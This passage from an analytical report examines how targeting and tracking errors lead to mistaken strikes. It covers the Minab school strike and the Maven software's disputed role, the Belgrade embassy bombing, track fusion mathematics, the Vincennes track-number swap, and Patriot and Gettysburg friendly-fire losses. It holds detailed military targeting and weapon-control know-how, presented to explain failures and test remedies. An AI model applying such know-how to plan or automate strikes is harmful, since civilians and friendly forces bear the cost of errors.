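Counts of the dead also differ:

| Who gives the figure | Total killed | Children |
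|---|---|---|
| General prosecutor in Minab, early April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian state media | at least 182 | at least 168 |
| Bloomberg | more than 150 | at least 123 |

The prosecutor's count, reported in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), is the most detailed. It lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The state-media total of 168 children and 14 teachers was already circulating in March, so the prosecutor's lower figure may be a correction, but news organisations were still using the higher one in July.

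### The dispute over AI's part

Many critics blamed AI in the first days after the strike. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti in March that humans were at fault. They said human analysts had built the target list, failed to recognise the changes in the satellite images, and missed public information about the school or never added it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school and Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings.

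That argument shows that software could have caught the error, but not that anyone had configured it to check for such errors. Also, much of what his sources described was the normal procedure for a deliberate target, and they spoke in the month the full inquiry began.

In September, people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who know the company's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract states.

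The March and September accounts are compatible. People gave the building its military label and then failed to correct it, and no source in either account claims that AI invented the label. The September account adds that some staff believed the software was checking for this kind of mistake. If so, the software may have made them check less carefully, even though it introduced no error. Maven also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which left fewer chances for anyone to become suspicious.

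It is harder to tell whether Maven made the strike more likely. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets, but this describes the campaign in general. An algorithm may have ranked the Minab site highly, or planners may have chosen it themselves and used Maven to keep track of it. Nobody has said publicly whether Claude, the language model inside Maven, did anything with this record.

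It is unclear whether Maven showed its users the warnings in MIDB and MARS. If Maven imported the record without its warning, users lost information that the database held, just as they do when a position is passed on without its error figure. If Maven displayed the warning, the staff who expected Maven to flag old information were shown such a flag. Palantir's reply does not settle this, because the underlying data could include a warning that never reached the screen. The answer would have to come from the system's logs or the Pentagon's report. Officials planned in October to hold back the report until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

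The press coverage includes only two investigations by news organisations, Bloomberg's and CNN's. The Straits Times, DeCamp and The New Indian Express rely on Bloomberg for the finding about AI, while Harici, Aydogan and Straight Arrow News summarise CNN. Both investigations use unnamed sources, and some officials may have spoken to both organisations.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The United States had attacked the wrong building with precise coordinates before, without using AI. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away.

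George Tenet, then director of the CIA, gave the American account to a congressional committee that July. CIA officers had the arms agency's street address but did not know which building it was. They estimated its position from the house numbers on parallel streets, a method that can find the right neighbourhood but cannot reliably identify a single building. They picked the embassy, and the bombs hit its coordinates.

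Later reviewers had little chance of noticing the error. The embassy had moved to that part of the city in 1996, but the databases they consulted still listed it at its old address, and none of the maps the officers had used showed it at the new one. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms agency and told colleagues so, but the strike went ahead. China rejected the explanation that the bombing was a mistake.

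The target's record at Minab had once been correct but went out of date. In Belgrade, the target's record was new and wrong from the start, and the outdated record was the one for the embassy. Checking only the age of the proposed target's record would therefore have missed the Belgrade error. Records of everything nearby that a strike must not hit also have to be current.

### Testing the proposed remedies

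**Expiry dates.** MIDB and MARS already warned users about old records, but commanders could still approve the targets. A stricter rule would block approval until an analyst had looked at a recent image and confirmed the site's use. That would probably have stopped the Minab strike, unless someone had renewed the record's expiry date without checking a recent image. The record should therefore store the date of the newest image separately from the date of the last review.

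The stricter rule would take up analysts' time. If a country has 10,000 fixed sites on file and each record expires after two years, analysts have to review 5,000 a year, or about 20 every working day, and most will not have changed. A runway's category rarely changes, while an office building's can change with the lease, so a single expiry period wastes effort on runways and may be too long for office buildings. Commanders will also want to be able to override the block in an emergency, and the rule adds little if overriding it is as easy as dismissing the present warnings.

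Linking the databases could have brought the 2019 note to the people who used the target record. To do so, the software would have had to recognise that a note about a walled-off building belonged to the record of a naval compound. When one site splits into a base and a school, somebody also has to create a second record. Otherwise the note may end up as a remark about the base, which can go unread. A safer design would withhold approval until a named analyst had answered any unresolved note.

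Links between databases spread mistakes as well as corrections. In the Belgrade case, reviewers were somewhat reassured by databases that all lacked the embassy's new address. If one database copies an entry from another, the match between them is not evidence that the entry is correct. A reviewer needs the provenance of both entries to detect the copying.

**Comparison with public maps and new imagery.** The targeting experts cited by The Decoder suggest automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. This seems the most promising remedy for the kind of error made at Minab, where the school appeared in public listings and its playground had been visible in overhead images for years. Software would also compare images of every target, instead of waiting for a reviewer to become suspicious, as in the process Albergotti describes.

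Public maps have gaps, though. The maps used in the Belgrade case did not have the embassy in the right place, and a school in a poor or remote area may not be on any map. A program can stop when a map shows a school at the site, but it should not take a missing entry as proof that the site is military. An enemy could also label a barracks as a school, so a match should lead to a human check instead of automatically removing the site from the target list.

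False alarms are another problem. Imagine 1,000 targets, of which 10 have changed from military to civilian use. A program that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce about 59 alerts, of which only about one in seven will be real. Reviewing these alerts is still far less work than examining all 1,000 sites by hand, but a tired reviewer who has dismissed six false alerts in a row may dismiss the seventh even if it is real. The program would also produce no alert for the tenth changed site. If staff take the lack of an alert as confirmation that the site is still military, they may check it less carefully than they would have without the program.

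Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. The Los Angeles Times gives no figures for anomalies caught, false alarms or missed errors.

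## Delayed updates, duplicate reports and swapped tracks

The position of a moving vehicle goes out of date in seconds, not over years as the record of the Minab school did. A system that follows a vehicle therefore has to keep replacing old reports with new ones and decide which object each new report describes. This can fail even when every sensor works, because reports can arrive late or twice, and one object's label can end up on another.

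### From separate reports to one track

Suppose a radar reports a truck at 12:00:00, driving east along a straight road at 15 m/s, and a drone's camera reports a vehicle near the same place at 12:00:04. Before comparing the two positions, a program has to calculate where the truck should be at 12:00:04, which is 60 m further east. Any disagreement between the radar's clock and the drone's adds error to this prediction.

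Prediction also makes the position less certain. If the radar's estimate of the truck's speed is wrong by 2 m/s, the predicted position is off by 8 m after four seconds and by 120 m after a minute. The system therefore stores each track with a covariance, a small table of numbers describing how large the errors probably are in each direction and how they vary together.

The program then has to decide whether the camera's vehicle is the radar's truck. It usually measures the gap between the predicted and reported positions against the error it expects in that direction. The result is the Mahalanobis distance, *d*:

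*d*² = (*z* − *ẑ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*z* − *ẑ*)

Here *z* is the reported position, *ẑ* is the predicted one, and *S* is the covariance of the difference between them, which combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the new report. If errors along the road and across it are independent, the formula divides the gap in each direction by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them. If the standard deviation is 40 m along the road and 10 m across it, a vehicle 60 m further along the road than predicted has a *d*² of (60/40)², or 2.25. A vehicle the same distance off to the side has a *d*² of (60/10)², or 36, and is probably a different vehicle.

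The largest *d*² that the system accepts is its gate. If the errors follow the bell curve, a gate of 9, or three standard deviations, accepts 1 − *e*^(−9/2), or 98.89%, of the correct matches in two dimensions. About one correct report in 90 falls outside, and the system may start a second track for it. *Localization-Uncertainty-Aware UAV Swarm Search for GNSS-Denied Maritime Surveillance* (2026), a paper on drones that search the sea without satellite navigation, uses the same three-sigma ellipse and states that it sets no firm limit on the actual errors.

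A wider gate rejects fewer correct reports but accepts more reports from nearby objects. If two trucks stop side by side at a junction and drive off again, a report from either truck can fit either track, and the program may give each truck the other's number. The positions would still be accurate, but if one truck had been labelled "hostile", the label would then follow the other.

### Old positions

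Delay adds a position error equal to the target's speed multiplied by the report's age. A truck moving at 15 m/s is 900 m from its reported position if the report arrives 60 seconds late. An airliner at 380 knots covers nearly 12 km in the same time. The CE90 in the message does not include this error. The expiry time may not help much either, because the sample Cursor on Target message was valid for two minutes, in which the truck could drive 1.8 km.

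Prediction removes most of the error if the truck keeps going. If the speed estimate is 10% off, the predicted position is 90 m wrong after a minute. But if the truck stopped just after the report, the prediction is 900 m too far along the road, and the old position would have been right. If the truck turned into a side road after 20 seconds, the prediction is about 850 m off.

A program can predict an object's current position only if it knows how old the report is. When a relay stamps a new time on a minute-old report, the receiver treats the old position as current and doesn't correct it for the delay. A clock that is two seconds off causes a smaller error, about 30 m for the truck and 390 m for the airliner.

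Reports can also arrive in the wrong order. If the receiver treats the last one to arrive as the newest, the truck's recorded position jumps backwards, and a speed calculated from the jump may show the truck reversing. Some systems keep a short history and insert the late report where it belongs. Simpler ones discard the report and lose any other information in it, such as a correction to the truck's identity.

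### Misaligned sensors

A radar that points one degree away from the direction recorded in its software will misplace everything it detects, by about 350 m at a range of 20 km. Suppose a second, correctly aligned radar tracks the same truck, and both have random errors with a standard deviation of 30 m in each direction. The difference between their reports should have a standard deviation of about 42 m in each direction, so a three-sigma gate would match reports up to 127 m apart. The two reports of the truck are about 350 m apart, so the system shows two trucks.

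If a commander has the first truck destroyed, the other may stay on the screen for a while. A second weapon fired at it would hit whatever is there, 350 m from any truck.

The same misalignment can make two trucks look like one. If a hill hides a different truck from each radar, the error may shift the second truck's reported position onto the first's. The merged track can then combine the position of one truck with the identity of the other. Staff can also cause mergers by widening the gate to remove duplicates. A 400 m gate removes the false second truck, but it also merges real trucks 300 m apart.

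A better fix is to measure the misalignment and subtract it. Both radars observe something whose position is known, such as a friendly vehicle that reports its GPS position, and the software works out the constant difference. If the radars were observing different vehicles during this step, the correction shifts every later track by the wrong amount.

### One report counted four times

Independent measurements of the same object improve an estimate because their errors partly cancel. If *n* sensors each have an error of 20 m, the error of their average is 20/√*n*, or 10 m for four sensors. Suppose instead that only one sensor has seen the truck, and its report reaches a headquarters by four routes: directly, through a drone, through a neighbouring unit and through an intelligence database. If the software treats the four copies as independent, it also calculates an error of 10 m, although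 the true error is still 20 m.

The problem can get even worse when two computers repeatedly exchange one report. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two systems that pass an estimate back and forth, each treating what it receives as new evidence. Their stated errors shrink towards zero even though there is only one piece of data. The text compares this to the way a rumour becomes "true" in society. If both systems start with the same report, with a stated error of 20 metres, and merge each other's estimate in every round, the apparent amount of evidence doubles each time. After ten rounds, their stated error is about 60 cm.

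Drones can share errors even without such loops. Some aircraft in the drone swarm work out their own positions from their distances to others, so two drones that used the same neighbour as a reference share that neighbour's error. Engineers call this "data incest". *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists further causes of shared errors, including overlapping observations and a common model of how targets move. If two drones both assume that the truck will drive straight on, they will make the same mistake when it turns.

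An error figure that is too small also makes later matching less reliable, because the gate depends on it. If a new sensor places the truck 35 m from its tracked position, a system using a 10 m error figure may reject the report and open a second track. The old track then keeps the 10 m figure, because the system has discarded the evidence that it was too small.

**Covariance intersection.** This method combines two estimates without knowing how their errors are related. The inverse of a covariance, *P*⁻¹, can be read as an amount of evidence. For independent estimates the amounts add up: *P*⁻¹ = *P*₁⁻¹ + *P*₂⁻¹. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead:

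*P*⁻¹ = *ωP*₁⁻¹ + (1 − *ω*)*P*₂⁻¹, with *ω* between 0 and 1

It weights the two positions in the same way. Because the weights add up to one, two copies of a report never count as more evidence than one copy. The uncertainty in the truck's position stays at 20 m however many times the same report comes back.

The drawback is that covariance intersection gives too little weight to real confirmation. If two sensors with 20-metre errors are independent, the correct combined error is 14 m, but covariance intersection still gives 20 m. Commanders may then wait for a measurement they don't need. The loss is smaller when the sensors complement each other. If one has an error of 10 m east-west and 40 m north-south, and the other has the reverse, treating them as independent gives 9.7 m in each direction. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives 13.7 m, which is still much better than 40 m.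 The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the loss of accuracy as modest. The method assumes that each input's stated error is accurate, and it provides no way to check whether the two inputs describe the same truck.

Another remedy is to keep each report's provenance, so that software can recognise a copy. *Event-Triggered Distributed Target Tracking via PRIMEX* (2026) compares the two approaches in a simulation of sensors that pass messages to one another. Its algorithms, which use this "information pedigree", came close to the accuracy of a central computer that receives every measurement. The result is good evidence for keeping provenance, but every simulated sensor had the same well-behaved random error, and real messages can lose their provenance in transit.

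A system can also monitor itself for such faults. For positions in two dimensions, *d*² should average about 2 over many correct matches. If it averages 8, the real errors are about twice as large as the system estimates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* advises treating a persistent mismatch as a sign of an overlooked correlation, timing error or faulty noise model. The check needs new observations, because four copies of one report agree perfectly with each other.

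### The track number on USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. AI played no part. The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner accurately the whole time, but the crew thought the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and several of them believed it was diving towards the ship. USS Gettysburg carried a later version of Aegis when it shot down a US Navy jet in 2024.

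The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used testimony and data tapes from the Vincennes to reconstruct the seven minutes between the first radar detection and the missiles' impact. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Airbus climbed steadily and stayed inside its air corridor. Its transponder sent only a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use.

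The F-14 label came from a reply matched to the wrong aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area from which his equipment accepted replies did not follow it and stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds. He saw a momentary Mode II reply, a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The inquiry concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

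The reports of a dive are harder to explain, because the tapes show that the airliner never descended before the missiles hit it. The inquiry did not claim to have settled the question, but it suggested that one operator, already convinced that he was watching an F-14, had either unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief or confused range with altitude.

Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, later gave a different explanation. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, reports it from interviews with him:

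1. The Vincennes filed the airliner under track number 4474 and shared it over Link 11, an older data link.
2. The frigate USS Sides had detected the same aircraft and reported it as 4131. Aegis recognised that the two tracks were one object and automatically adopted 4131. Nothing alerted the operators to the change.
3. The number 4474 was now free. The destroyer USS Spruance gave it to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft that was descending over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship joining the link brought that track into the Vincennes's picture.
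4. When the airliner was about 20 nautical miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and read out the A-6's figures.

The inquiry supports part of this account. Its timeline gives both track numbers for the airliner, first 4474 and then 4131. It also records that an operator called up 4474 for five seconds at about the time Rogers describes, and by then the number clearly belonged to another aircraft:

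| At about 06:52 GMT | Flight 655, track 4131 | Aircraft under track 4474 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the Vincennes | 20 nautical miles | 110 nautical miles |
| Direction from the ship | about 20° (north-north-east) | 139° (south-east) |
| Altitude | 10,000 feet and climbing | 11,900 feet |
| Speed | 360 knots | 448 knots |

The published inquiry, which has deletions, draws no conclusion from this entry. It states that no track crossover occurred on Link 11, giving as its reason that no two aircraft shared the number 4131. Rogers's explanation concerns the reuse of 4474, which that finding doesn't address.

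It is still an inference that somebody read the A-6's figures to Rogers and that he took them for the airliner's. Dotterway plotted the recorded positions and found that range and altitude fit a straight line almost perfectly once she removed the 4474 entry. This confirms that the entry belonged to a second aircraft, as its range already suggests, but the plot can't show what anyone said aloud. Rogers also had an obvious interest in an explanation that moved some of the blame from his crew to the system.

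The timing is another difficulty. According to the inquiry, Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away, at 06:53:45, when one operator began to report a descent. By then the system had already deleted 4474, forty seconds after the operator called it up. So the A-6 may have started the belief that the airliner was diving, but it can't have supplied fresh readings for the reports the operator remembered giving at 11, 10 and 9 miles. Some crew members recalled a descent at about 20 miles, which fits Rogers's version better, but their memories are weak evidence. One remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

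Later accounts differ in how firmly they state the explanation. *The Vicennes incident*, another paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, treats the swapped numbers as one possible explanation. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), writing as director of the US Navy's history office, presents it as fact and writes that the report of a descent "was true, but for the wrong aircraft". He lists the official inquiry as a source, but the published inquiry doesn't say this.

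Senior officers also disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was approaching and did not answer warnings. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal.

The inquiry recommended studying a way to make the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft, and considering an altitude display on the ship's large screens. If Rogers is right, operators also needed a warning whenever a track's number changed, and a delay before anyone could reuse the old one. An even simpler check would have been to say the aircraft's position along with its track number. "4474 is descending" sounds like an answer to the captain's question, but "4474, 110 miles to the south-east, is descending"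 would have told him that it was the wrong aircraft.

### When the weapon searches for itself

On the Vincennes, the person who asked about a track could at least have noticed an odd answer. An automated weapon with a seeker may receive a reported position, fly there and look for something of the right shape. If the report is old or inaccurate, the seeker has to search a larger area, which may contain another object of the same kind that it mistakes for the target.

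If similar objects are scattered at random, the chance that at least one wrong one lies inside the search area is 1 − exp(−density × area). Take two other similar trucks per square kilometre, and a target that could have driven at 15 m/s in any direction since the report:

| Age of the report | Radius the weapon must search | Chance of at least one wrong truck inside |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 100 m | 6% |
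| 20 seconds | 300 m | 43% |
| 33 seconds | 500 m | 79% |
| 60 seconds | 900 m | 99% |

The weapon doesn't always hit a wrong truck when there is one inside the circle. If the real target is also there and the seeker can't distinguish between the trucks, it picks a wrong one about 3% of the time at 100 m and 50% at 500 m. If the real target has left the circle, every truck the seeker finds is a wrong one, and the weapon is more likely to hit one whose shape perfectly matches the target's.

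Real trucks also gather on roads and in car parks, so an average density across a whole district understates the risk in a depot and overstates it in an empty field. A smaller search area lowers the risk but makes the weapon more likely to find nothing, so its designers have to decide what it does in that case. If it falls back on the original coordinates, it may strike a place the truck has left.

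A crew can ask for an update before firing. If a drone still has the truck in view and its new position arrives within seven seconds, the area where the truck could be shrinks from a 900-metre circle to a 100-metre one. The crew can also describe what they see, ask whether the target had a canvas cover, or decide to wait. An automated weapon with a working data link can also receive the new position.

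Asking for an updated position helps only if someone has observed the target again. An operator may answer promptly but repeat the last stored position, and if the exchange takes 30 seconds, the truck has moved another 450 m. A second observer doesn't help either if he keeps his assessment to himself. According to Cox, the captain of the Sides had judged Flight 655 to be a civilian airliner, but he assumed that the Vincennes had better information and did not pass his assessment on. The admiral who agreed to the engagement had no usable real-time data link to check the Vincennes's report, though he told the ship to warn the aircraft first.

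### Updates and cancellations that don't arrive

A lost position report does little lasting harm if another follows a few seconds later, but a lost identity update can matter for much longer. If a headquarters corrects a truck from "hostile" to "neutral" and sends the correction only once, a unit that misses it will keep receiving accurate new positions for a truck it still believes is hostile. Regular updates make the track look reliable. Systems can reduce this risk by repeating the full identity with every position, though this makes messages longer.

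Cancelling a strike is harder because time is limited. A missile flying 50 km at 250 m/s takes 200 seconds to arrive. If an analyst notices after 150 seconds that the target is a bus, and it then takes 30 seconds to reach someone with authority, 15 for that person to decide and 10 to transmit the order, the cancellation arrives five seconds after the missile. A bomb with no radio receiver can't be recalled once the aircraft has released it.

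The sender also needs to know whether the message arrived. If each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, three independent attempts leave a 0.1% chance that none gets through. But jamming or a mountain can block all three, so the real risk may be close to 10%. Assuming that the attempts are independent is the same mistake as counting one report several times.

Designers can let a weapon continue unless it receives a cancellation, or let it continue only while it keeps receiving permission. Under the first rule, the weapon attacks even if a cancellation was sent but lost. Under the second, a broken link stops the attack, so an enemy can protect its forces by jamming the signal. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may search reduce the harm under either rule, because the weapon can follow them without receiving a radio message.

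Even a cancellation that arrives in time can fail. If it names a track number that the system has since changed, it may cancel nothing, or cancel the strike on another target. It can also arrive before the order it is meant to stop, and a receiver that discards cancellations for orders it has not received will then carry out the order when it arrives. And if a relay sends a second copy of the original order with a new time, a system that acts on the latest timestamp will put the cancelled target back on its list. To prevent these failures, each order needs a permanent identifier, and the receiver has to keep a record of the cancelled ones.

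## Friendly aircraft taken for hostile ones in shared air pictures

The crew of the Vincennes tracked Flight 655 accurately but misidentified it. Air-defence crews have made the same mistake with their own side's aircraft. American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down another F/A-18 in December 2024, and Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026. The published findings on the 2003 and 2024 cases describe a lot of automation but no AI, and little is public about the Kuwaiti case.

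An air defense crew usually works from an air picture, a display of tracks that combines its own radar data with reports other units send by data link. The crew must identify each track and may have a minute or less to do so.

### How a crew identifies an aircraft

Identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an aircraft's transponder answers a coded question, is often the quickest way to check whether an aircraft is friendly. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry into the loss, mentions five modes of IFF. Mode 1 is an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq, and Mode 4 is encrypted. American forces have since replaced Mode 4 with Mode 5.

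A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy can't easily forge one. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since a friendly jet with a failed transponder is as silent as an enemy missile. Replies also go missing at the receiving end, where the crew's equipment may lack the codes for one of the modes or its software may fail to attach a good reply to the aircraft's track. The operator's display looks the same in all of these cases.

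Aircraft on Link 16 also broadcast their own position and identity in a message called PPLI, for "precise participant location and identification", which the naval blog Station HYPO explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. The message helps only if the link is working and the receiving system matches the message to the right radar track.

An air-defence crew can also check the flight plan. Planners give returning aircraft set routes, heights and speeds, and a carrier's crew knows which of its jets are still in the air. But plans change during a battle, and the air-defence crew needs the current version.

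The last kind of evidence is how the aircraft flies. Speed and height easily separate a helicopter from a missile. They are less useful for a jet descending towards its base, which can look like a missile diving at a radar next to the runway.

### What a missing reply is worth

As an illustration, suppose 20 friendly aircraft and one hostile one are near a ship, and the hostile one never replies to IFF. If 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, an average of 0.4 friendly aircraft are silent, so a silent aircraft has a 1/(1 + 0.4), or 71%, chance of being hostile. If 30% fail to reply, an average of six are silent, and the chance drops to 1/(1 + 6), or 14%.

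| Friendly aircraft that fail to reply | Average number of silent friends | Chance that a silent aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 71% |
| 10% | 2 | 33% |
| 30% | 6 | 14% |
| 100%, because the ship's own equipment has failed | 20 | 5% |

In the last row the chance is 1 in 21, the same as before anyone sent the question. A crew that doesn't know its equipment has failed may still interpret the silence as if the first row applied.

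The result also depends on how many friendly aircraft the crew thinks are in the air. If the crew wrongly believes that they have all landed, every aircraft that doesn't reply to IFF seems certain to be hostile, however unreliable the system is.

More evidence helps if it separates friends from enemies in the situation at hand. Suppose 90% of enemy missiles fit a certain flight profile and 5% of friendly aircraft do. If 30% of friendly aircraft are silent, a silent aircraft that fits the profile has a 75% chance of being hostile. But if the friendly jets are coming in to land beside the battery, perhaps half of them fit the profile, and the chance drops to 23%.

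A missing Link 16 position helps in the same way if it is independent of the missing IFF reply. If 30% of friendly aircraft lack a position and 30% lack a reply, 9% lack both, and the chance that an aircraft lacking both is hostile rises from 14% to 36%. If a single software fault removes both, the missing position adds no information and the chance stays at 14%.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

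The Patriot is a ground-based system that can shoot down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq it was used to stop ballistic missiles. It had no air-defence role, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Tornado was descending through about 18,000 feet towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query, got no reply, and fired, killing both men in the aircraft instantly.

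The Patriot's computer had supplied the false identity. It classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, so the crew's own IFF check may have added little. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes a newspaper report on the shootdown, but the board describes programmed criteria and does not mention a model that learned from data.

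The Tornado's ground crew had checked its Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any IFF question during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The crew had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but no reason to use it.

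The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor because a Mode 1 reply would have given the crew a second chance to recognise the Tornado. The codes would have made no difference, though, if the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole transponder.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew talked to its battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The crew had no data link and couldn't see the wider air picture. The board thought a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

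Training also contributed, because Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised against generic threats more than they had practised spotting false alarms. This crew had about a minute to decide. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

American and British officials differed in emphasis. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's conclusion that a failed transponder led the Patriot to misidentify the aircraft and that the crew followed its procedures. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British board's findings fit the evidence better. The broken transponder kept the Tornado from identifying itself, and this was enough to get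 it shot down because the criteria were broad and the battery was isolated.

Much less is public about the American F/A-18 that a Patriot shot down in April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the public summary covers the two shootdowns together. The summary indicates that the system classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, a stranger mistake than the one with the Tornado, but it gives no sequence of events. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Fox News reported that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first.

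The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also criticised the assumption that Patriot, Aegis and airborne radars routinely shared and matched their tracks. The links and software needed to do this were "simply not there", and a Patriot battery could be operating very much alone.

The board's third criticism was that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, when operators have no time to examine each track. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, which the board described as a ratio of 4,000 friendly aircraft to each enemy missile.

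At that ratio, most of the objects that even a good IFF system flags as suspect are friendly. If 2% of 4,000 friendly aircraft fail to reply, there are 80 of them for each enemy, and an object that doesn't reply has about a 1% chance of being hostile. This calculation exaggerates the problem for any one battery, which never saw all those flights at once and could rule out most of them by their speed and course. But it does show why rare failures mattered. The rate of two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one per 20,000 sorties.

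### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Twenty-one years later, the US Navy shot down one of its own jets with a newer and better-connected system. The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Hours after the group's first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, they responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, sooner than the cruiser's crew had expected. At about 11:25 p.m. GMT on 21 December (22 December local time), the Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles within about a minute at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier.

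The first missile destroyed a jet that had been refuelling others. Its pilot and weapons officer saw the missile turn towards them and ejected in time. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser had also tracked a third friendly aircraft as a threat but didn't fire at it.

The Navy published its investigation a year later, with heavy deletions. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members challenging a doubtful decision. The summary mentions no equipment failures, but the 152-page investigation, which several news organisations quote at length, describes many.

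Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks. Marine Corps Times reports that it was out from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. on the night of the shootdown. The outage ended more than two hours before the Gettysburg fired, so it can't by itself explain why the two jets lacked a friendly label. The investigators also listed a fault in the PPLI messages, which may have hidden the jets' own position reports even while the link was up.

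The IFF faults were more varied. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list, which includes:

- stale IFF data on the display
- Mode 5 replies that the display didn't show
- IFF that didn't correlate with the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network through which ships and aircraft share radar measurements
- "spiral tracks", which the quoted passage doesn't explain.

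Several of these faults can make a friendly aircraft look silent or out of place on the screen even when it replies correctly. The published accounts don't establish which fault affected the two jets. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account of the investigation, according to which the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. If that second-hand figure is right, the lack of a reply on this ship's systems was poor evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

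According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators didn't know about the IFF malfunction. They saw the jets as unknown contacts. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed on the carrier. As in the example above, that belief makes every unidentified aircraft look hostile.

Other checks were weaker than usual at the time. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored full coverage only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and it took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen. When commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence during the attack, the captain was surprised and told his superiors he was concerned.

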